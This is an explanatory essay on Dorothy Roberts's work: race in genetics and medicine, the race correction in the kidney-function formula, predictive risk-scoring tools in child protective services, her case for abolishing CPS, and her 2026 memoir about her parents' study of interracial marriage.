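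In 2005, Risch's group sorted 3,636 Americans and Taiwanese into genetic clusters using 326 DNA markers, then compared the clusters with people's self-reported race or ethnicity. Only five people fell in a cluster that didn't match what they had reported.

This is consistent with Roberts's point that most variation lies within races. One marker reveals little about where a person's ancestors lived, but hundreds of markers together can identify the continent almost without error. But a doctor usually needs to know about one or two variants that affect a patient's response to a particular drug, and race is a much poorer guide to those.

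The official recommendation is to start Asian patients on a lower dose of the cholesterol drug Crestor, because Asian participants in studies had a higher risk of muscle damage. Roberts replies that some white, Black and Hispanic patients have the same genetic susceptibility, and a doctor who goes by race will give them the higher dose. She would rather ask why the usual dose is so risky. That is a fair question for the manufacturer, but it doesn't help a doctor treating an Asian patient without a genetic test. Burchard has the stronger argument in this case, because a crude warning is still useful when nothing better is available.

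Roberts argues that doctors and researchers can often use something better than race. In her 2015 TED talk, *The problem with race-based medicine*, she asks what would happen if doctors stopped using race as "a crude proxy" and dealt with the more important factor behind it. She extended the idea to research in a February 2016 *Science* article with the historian of public health Michael Yudell, the geneticist Sarah Tishkoff and the curator Rob DeSalle. They urged scientific journals and societies to replace racial terms with "ancestry" or "population". They define ancestry as how a person is related to others in a genealogy, whereas race assigns the person to a group defined in advance. They wanted researchers to record geographic ancestry, culture, income or language separately, depending on the research question.

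The article partly agrees with Burchard, accepting that inherited differences between populations can matter. His research also gives the article some support. In 2010 he and other researchers found that African Americans with a higher share of African ancestry had lower lung function on average, a pattern that the label "Black" hides. The finding doesn't establish a genetic cause, because people with more African ancestry may also have faced more discrimination or breathed more polluted air. The proposal would achieve little, though, if scientists kept sorting people by continent and simply called the groups "ancestries".

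Roberts later sat on a National Academies committee on the use of race in genetics research. In its 2023 report, the committee recommended that researchers not use race as a proxy for human genetic variation.

### The Penn professorship and its program

Roberts joined Penn on July 1, 2012, the year after *Fatal Invention* came out. She was the university's fourteenth Penn Integrates Knowledge professor and the first Black woman among them. Amy Gutmann, then Penn's president, had created these posts in 2005 for scholars who work across disciplines. Roberts holds a joint appointment in the law school and the sociology department. At Northwestern she had traveled between the law school in Chicago and a research institute in Evanston, and Omnia, Penn's arts and sciences magazine, lists the single campus among Penn's attractions. In Penn Law's *Dorothy Roberts, the 14th Penn Integrates Knowledge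 professor*, she says that she had found ways to work across disciplines elsewhere, but with less support from the university.

Roberts founded and directs the Penn Program on Race, Science and Society, which she dates to 2013. Speakers at its first symposium, in 2014, included the geneticist Charles Rotimi and the anthropologist Jonathan Marks, according to PHENND's *The Future of Race and Science Symposium*. The program describes its purpose as contesting racism, promoting social justice and dispelling "the myth that race is a natural division of human beings." It therefore starts from the position that biological races don't exist, and most of its work concerns what follows from that, such as how to study high infant mortality among African Americans without assuming a genetic cause.

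One of its projects, Penn Medicine and the Afterlives of Slavery, investigates the university's medical school, the oldest in the country. Morton studied there, and Penn also taught or employed Samuel Cartwright and Josiah Nott, two other physicians who promoted racial science. The project also covers Albert Kligman, a twentieth-century Penn dermatologist who tested dangerous substances on inmates of Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia.

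In April 2018 the program held an international symposium on how scientists in different countries define and use race. Roberts took up the same theme in *Ordering the Human: The Global Spread of Racial Science* (2024), a collection of essays she edited with Eram Alam and Natalie Shibley, a former postdoctoral fellow of the program.

At Penn, Roberts also had time for a project inherited from her parents. Her father, a white anthropologist, began interviewing interracial couples in Chicago in 1937, and her mother, a Black Jamaican immigrant, later joined him. They never finished their book, and he left 25 boxes of files when he died in 2001. Roberts used them for academic articles and then for *The Mixed Marriage Project*, a memoir published in February 2026. Her father believed that people who lived intimately together would recognize each other's humanity. Roberts told Jacobs that intimacy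 was not enough, because Black and white people had lived at close quarters on plantations and it took abolition to change anything.

### Race correction and the kidney formula

A race correction is a term in a clinical formula that changes a result according to the patient's recorded race. Roberts uses the example of the spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out. Many models had a race setting, which she traces to the belief that enslaved Africans were born with weaker lungs. In Omnia, she asked what a doctor should enter for a patient who identifies as Black but whose ancestors came mostly from Europe or Asia.

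The correction with the clearest consequences was in the standard test of kidney function. Doctors want to know the glomerular filtration rate, or how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter, the equation that the research group CKD-EPI introduced in 2009 was:

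estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The researchers added the last term because Black people in their data had higher measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. Roberts asked in her TED talk why a doctor should assume she had more muscle than a female bodybuilder.

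Suppose two 50-year-old men each have a creatinine level of 3.69. The formula gives 18.0 for the man who isn't Black and 18.0 × 1.159, or 20.9, for the Black man. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up time on the kidney transplant waiting list only when the estimate falls to 20 or below. Only the first man qualifies, although the two blood tests are identical. The Black man has to wait until his figure before the multiplication drops to about 17.3.

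Roberts published two articles on the subject in 2021. "Abolish Race Correction", in *The Lancet*, called on medicine to abandon such adjustments altogether. The other, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined how doctors learn to think this way. She and ten co-authors, led by Christina Amutah, reviewed more than 880 lectures from one medical school's preclinical courses. They found lecturers giving disease rates by race without mentioning social causes, linking particular diseases to particular races, and teaching guidelines that treat patients differently by race. Although they studied only one school, their findings were consistent with a 2016 survey, mostly of medical students, in which many respondents believed that Black people feel less pain or have thicker skin.

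Many others campaigned against the kidney formula, including medical students and kidney specialists at their own hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology took the decisive step of recommending a new equation without race. That equation gives a result of 19.1 for both men in the example, so both qualify.

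Dropping race made the estimates less accurate. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, checked several versions against direct measurements. The 2009 formula's estimates were typically 3.7 points too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for everyone else. Deleting the multiplier alone would have made the estimates for Black patients 7.1 points too low. The new equation's estimates are 3.6 points too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because a doctor may withhold a drug such as metformin or turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

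By these figures, the multiplier corrected for a real average difference but overshot, and removing it alone would have made the estimates for Black patients worse. But Inker's team also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the gap between Black patients and others. Roberts had recommended the same general approach of measuring a trait directly instead of guessing it from race. The cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and many laboratories don't run it routinely.

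The national transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify the Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received credit, averaging two years each. Waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, so for many of them this was a large correction. The change did not increase the supply of kidneys, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

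### Honors

Roberts told the student newspaper in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *‘Capstone of my career’* (2025) that she would retire in June 2027. Her main honors since moving to Penn are:

- 2017: election to the National Academy of Medicine
- 2022: election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences
- 2023: election to the American Philosophical Society
- 2024: a fellowship from the MacArthur Foundation, and an honorary doctorate from the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland, which RCSI's *Honorary Doctorate Award* records
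- 2025: the Bioethics Founders' Award, which she and the British philosopher John Harris both received, as announced in The Hastings Center's *Hastings Center Recognizes John Harris and Dorothy Roberts* (2025)
- 2025: places on *Time* magazine's "The Closers" list of 25 Black leaders and on the STATUS List of the health news site STAT

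## Risk-scoring software and the call to abolish child protective services, 2019–2026

The kidney formula changed results for Black patients, but even software that ignores race can treat Black people differently if it learns from records shaped by earlier discrimination. Roberts considered such software in "Digitizing the Carceral State" (*Harvard Law Review*, April 2019), a review of *Automating Inequality* (2018). In that book, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks investigated Indiana's automated welfare system, a Los Angeles database that ranked homeless people for housing, and a tool for screening calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

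Roberts valued the book for examining programs the public tends to see as benevolent. She wrote that their main features, "big data collection, automated decisionmaking, and predictive analytics", were also spreading through criminal justice. The "carceral state" of her title is the network of agencies that control people by surveillance and punishment, and she counts CPS among them.

Roberts makes two criticisms of predictive risk models, which use past records to estimate the chance of a future event. The first is that the records are biased. If caseworkers have watched Black neighborhoods more closely than others, a model trained on their files will rate families there as riskier. Better data could in principle reduce this problem.

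The other criticism would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. In Roberts's account, CPS responds to families in need by investigating them and threatening to take their children, so a tool that identified those families without error would only help CPS choose more accurately which families to investigate and threaten.

### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Allegheny County began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the hotline, a screener records the allegation and decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the tool matters mainly for the others, many of which concern neglect.

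The software looks up household members in government records. These include Medicaid, behavioral health and criminal justice data, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an overview by the technology vendor CAI. A model trained on earlier calls estimates each child's chance of entering foster care within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Under county policy, the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides that default.

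The scores are informative but far from certain. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, report an accuracy of 0.72 for the Allegheny model on a standard measure. This means that, given one random child who later entered foster care and one who didn't, the model would score the first child higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a similar Colorado tool, a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of removal and a score of 15 only a 14 percent chance, but caseworkers there seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

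Both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can be biased. Eubanks objected that county files mostly describe people who use public services, while parents who pay privately for therapy or drug treatment don't appear in them. The model also predicts a decision by CPS rather than abuse by a parent. If CPS removes Black children more readily than white children at equal risk, the model's predictions will reflect that difference. The designers' best reply is that high-scoring children also go to hospital with injuries more often than low-scoring ones, and hospital injuries don't depend on a caseworker's opinion.

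### What happened when caseworkers used the scores

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of screening decisions in Allegheny County and interviewed the screeners. They calculated that if the county had followed the scores alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The screeners' decisions produced a gap of 9 points. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives an example of what they had to weigh. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine use and an unsupervised one-year-old, and the parents' records showed past drug problems. But a worker who visited found a clean house, which a model built on such records could not have taken into account, and a mother who had been sober for a year, although the father said he was using again.

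An Associated Press investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center similarly reported that the tool, used alone, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others. County officials called such calculations hypothetical because the tool is never used alone.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared how Black and white children were treated before and after the county introduced the tool, using a further comparison group to separate its effect from other trends. They found that racial gaps narrowed in screening decisions and, among investigated families, in case openings and child removals. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have a stake in the result.

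These findings are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and her co-authors compared screeners who had the tool with those who did not. Screeners may do better with the tool than without it, even if the tool alone would do worse than both groups.

An earlier evaluation for the county was less encouraging. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), it found that part of the gain in accuracy faded and that there were no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes. Allegheny County (2019) also reported that the tool hadn't made the eleven busiest screeners significantly more consistent with one another, though a modest effect could have been missed in such a small group.

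In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, the sociologist Eiermann looked beyond Allegheny, at more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, caseworkers confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children. These results complicate any judgment of the software by race alone, and are closer to what Roberts would expect of an agency that she says exists to police poor families.

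The Colorado trial provides the best evidence on whether the scores protect children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly divided the households of 4,681 reported children in a large county into two halves. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see the scores for only one half. They recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records.

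Hospital visits for injuries were 21 percent lower in the group with scores, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. An earlier version of the study reported a 29 percent drop. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. The benefit is therefore plausible, but the study needs to be replicated.

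The teams' notes suggest that having the family's history summarized in a number left them more time to discuss the new allegation and what had changed at home. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Before they had the scores, the teams investigated low-risk Black children much more often than other low-risk children, and access to the scores reduced that difference. But only about 170 of the children, or 3.6 percent, were Black. Grimon and Mills also estimated that following the scores automatically would have increased surveillance of Hispanic and poor children.

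A second randomized trial had a different result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw the scores when deciding which cases needed closer attention. Access to the scores increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall may reflect the extra placements, since parents have less opportunity to mistreat a child who lives elsewhere. The economists found no sign that the racial gap widened.

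So the evidence supports the first criticism for software acting alone, but it gives little reason to think that scores make caseworkers more biased against Black families. On the second criticism, the Northampton result is what Roberts would fear, because a tool that worked as intended sent more children into foster care. Whether that was harmful depends on how those children would have fared at home, so the dispute over the software becomes one about CPS itself.

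### Where the tools stand in 2026

California dropped a planned risk-scoring model in 2022, and Oregon stopped using its own the same year. According to NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group that wants fewer children removed from their families, California officials concluded that the California model overlooked threats to safety and risked worsening racial bias.

The federal government now encourages the use of risk-scoring tools. A paper by the think tank FREOPP cites a 2026 brief from the Administration for Children and Families, which oversees federal child welfare policy, on how predictive models could improve child safety. CAI's overview describes a $6 million program that would fund ten to fifteen demonstration sites at $400,000 to $600,000 each. Allegheny County also uses a separate model to decide which parents of newborns to offer extra voluntary help. This newborn model is a fairer test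 of whether prediction has to be punitive, provided the county keeps its scores away from investigators.

### From reform to abolition

Seven months after the Eubanks review, the *Harvard Law Review* published *Abolition Constitutionalism* (2019), Roberts's foreword to its annual survey of the Supreme Court. In it, she argued for a society without prisons and looked for support in the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War. She uses "abolition" to mean dismantling prisons, police and child protective services while building other ways to meet the needs they claim to serve.

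The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery "except as a punishment for crime", and Southern states exploited the exception by convicting Black people and leasing them out as laborers. Roberts argued that the antislavery movement had wanted much more than the courts later allowed, and that activists today could revive its reading of the Reconstruction amendments. She did not expect the current justices to agree. As in 1991, she thought a constitutional argument was worth making even if it lost in court, this time because it could teach the public what justice requires.

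Abolitionists worry that improving a prison makes it easier to defend, so she also needed a way to tell useful changes from harmful ones. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, highlights her answer, "nonreformist reforms", which reduce an oppressive system's power. Closing a prison would qualify, unlike building a more comfortable one.

The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 brought abolition to a much larger audience. Some protesters wanted cities to move money from the police to health and human services departments. In an article that June, Roberts warned that these departments often include CPS, so the money could pay for a different kind of policing. "Family policing" became her usual name for the child welfare system.

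In *To Abolish Family Policing*, an interview with Samudzi and Abdurahman, Roberts said that when she first called for abolishing CPS, in 2001, she didn't know what abolition meant and knew of no coherent movement for it. The closest thing she had seen was a group of about ten Black mothers who met in a Chicago church basement to try to get their children back. In her 2021 keynote, she attributed her change of mind to the failure of reforms like the Braam settlement, the growth of the prison abolition movement, and organizing by parents and young people who had been through the system. She noted that Illinois was running its child welfare agency under more than ten court-supervised agreements, one dating from 1988.

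### The case made in *Torn Apart*

In *Torn Apart*, published in April 2022, Roberts argues that CPS is working as designed, so better training or smaller caseloads will not repair it. She traces its origins to the sale of enslaved children away from their parents, the forced apprenticeship of freed Black children to former slave owners, and the removal of Native American children from their tribes.

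The history is the weakest part of the argument for abolition. Countries with no comparable history of slavery also have agencies that investigate parents and remove children, which suggests that such agencies exist partly for other reasons. Roberts's account of how CPS works today is more persuasive.

Much of that account is about how hard it is to refuse an investigator. Parents who won't open the door risk looking guilty, and few know whether they may refuse. Roberts describes the case of Vanessa Peoples, a Black nursing student in Colorado whose toddler wandered off at a family picnic in 2017. A stranger called the police, who charged Peoples. A caseworker later came to the house, got no answer and called the police, who ended up tying Peoples's hands and feet together behind her back.

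Mandated reporting makes it risky for parents to ask for help. Every state requires teachers, doctors and social workers to report suspected maltreatment, so the people a struggling mother might turn to are also the most likely to report her. Roberts adds that the broad powers of child protective services let a government enforce its own idea of a proper family. In 2022, for instance, the governor of Texas directed the state's agency to investigate parents whose transgender children received gender-affirming care.

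She wants the government to spend CPS's money instead on what families lack, including cash, housing, health care and child care, without investigating families who accept the help. Relatives, neighbors and community groups would do more of the work of keeping children safe. In the meantime, she supports steps that shrink the agency's power, such as giving parents a lawyer when an investigation starts, requiring consent before hospitals drug-test mothers and newborns, and repealing the Adoption and Safe Families Act, a 1997 law that sped up the permanent termination of parents' rights.

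Two studies provide good evidence for parts of this program, though neither tested the effects of abolishing CPS. In an experiment, Wisconsin let some mothers on welfare keep all the child support that fathers paid and withheld part of it from others. Maria Cancian and colleagues reported in 2013 that the first group was about 10 percent less likely to have a maltreatment report that CPS accepted for investigation, although the extra income was small. In New York City, Lucas Gerber and colleagues (2019) compared parents represented by offices that combined lawyers with social workers to parents represented by lawyers working alone. Children of parents in the first group spent on average 118 fewer days in foster care over four years, and the researchers found no increase in later maltreatment.

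### Children in severe danger

Naomi Schaefer Riley, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and the author of *No Way to Treat a Child* (2021), thinks Roberts is wrong about why children enter foster care. Riley believes the usual causes are addiction, mental illness and violence, which money or better housing will not cure. She argues that leaving more Black children in such homes to make the statistics racially equal would sacrifice their safety.

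Richard Barth, a professor of social work at the University of Maryland, and colleagues made a more technical case in "Research to Consider While Effectively Re-Designing Child Welfare Services" (2022). They object that critics of CPS often compare foster children with children in general. Foster children do badly on average, but most had been through a great deal before entering foster care, so the fair comparison is with similar children who stayed home. On that comparison, Barth's group finds little evidence that foster care itself typically causes the bad outcomes. They want to improve the system and warn against basing its replacement on mistaken premises.

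Both criticisms lead to the question Roberts hears most often: who would protect a child whose parents are torturing or starving them? About 2,000 American children die of abuse or neglect each year. Roberts answers that CPS doesn't reliably protect these children now. It already knew many of the families in which a child died, and it spends much of its time on families who pose no such danger. Foster care also exposes children to abuse. She thinks of abolition as gradual, with communities building other forms of safety as the agency shrinks.

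When New York City closed its schools in the spring of 2020, reports to CPS fell steeply and the agency removed far fewer children, which gave some idea of what a smaller system would look like. The law professor Anna Arons called this "an unintended abolition" and found no surge of injured children when the city reopened. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the city kept its power to remove children in emergencies and Congress was sending families money at the same time.

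Roberts is right that the present system fails many children in severe danger, but the Colorado trial suggests that they would be less safe without it. If choosing more carefully which families to investigate can prevent injuries, some investigations protect children, and ending investigations would remove that protection. Grimon and Mills also calculated that in California, most children whom CPS confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that the agency never investigated.

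Community care also doesn't settle who may act when a violent parent refuses all help. A grandmother can take in a child if the parents agree. If they don't, someone needs the legal authority to enter the home and take the child, and Roberts wants to abolish the police as well as CPS. A society could give that authority to a much smaller body, limited to serious abuse and supervised by a court, but the state would still have the power to remove children. Most of her interim proposals would be worth considering even if the state had to keep that power.

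### Changes in law and policy

Several governments have adopted measures that resemble those proposals, though usually for their own reasons. In November 2020 New York City's public hospitals began requiring written consent before testing pregnant patients for drugs. Texas narrowed its definition of neglect in 2021 to parental conduct that puts a child in immediate danger, and in 2023 it required investigators to tell parents their rights. Conservative lawmakers who worry about government interference in the family led the Texas changes, which suggests that limits on CPS can win support from people who share few of Roberts's other views.

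Minnesota's African American Family Preservation and Child Welfare Disproportionality Act (2024) addresses race more directly. It keeps CPS, which no state has abolished, but requires agencies to make "active efforts" to keep Black children and children from other overrepresented groups with their families. Federal law requires only "reasonable efforts," a lower standard. Minnesota is phasing the law in and is due to apply it statewide in January 2027.

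### *The Mixed Marriage Project*

Roberts's 2026 memoir, *The Mixed Marriage Project*, is about her own family, which the state left alone. She grew up assuming that her father, Robert Roberts, studied interracial couples because he had married a Black woman. She discovered from his files that he had started the interviews as a 21-year-old graduate student, well before he met her mother, Iris. He and Iris later interviewed hundreds of people, some of whom had married in the nineteenth century.

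Her father's own interviews gave Roberts some of the evidence against his hope that intermarriage would gradually end racism. In "Crossing Two Color Lines", an article based on the files, she described how segregation limited where the couples could live. White landlords and neighbors kept them out of white neighborhoods, so a white woman who married a Black man usually moved to a Black neighborhood. Her marriage did nothing to integrate the white neighborhood she had left.

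Social psychologists have found some support for her father's view. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of contact between groups and found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, though the effect was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.21. These studies measured individual attitudes, while Roberts is chiefly concerned with institutions. A city can become more tolerant of mixed couples and still have segregated housing. But attitudes influence which laws voters will accept, so her father may have been right that contact helps, even if he expected too much from it.
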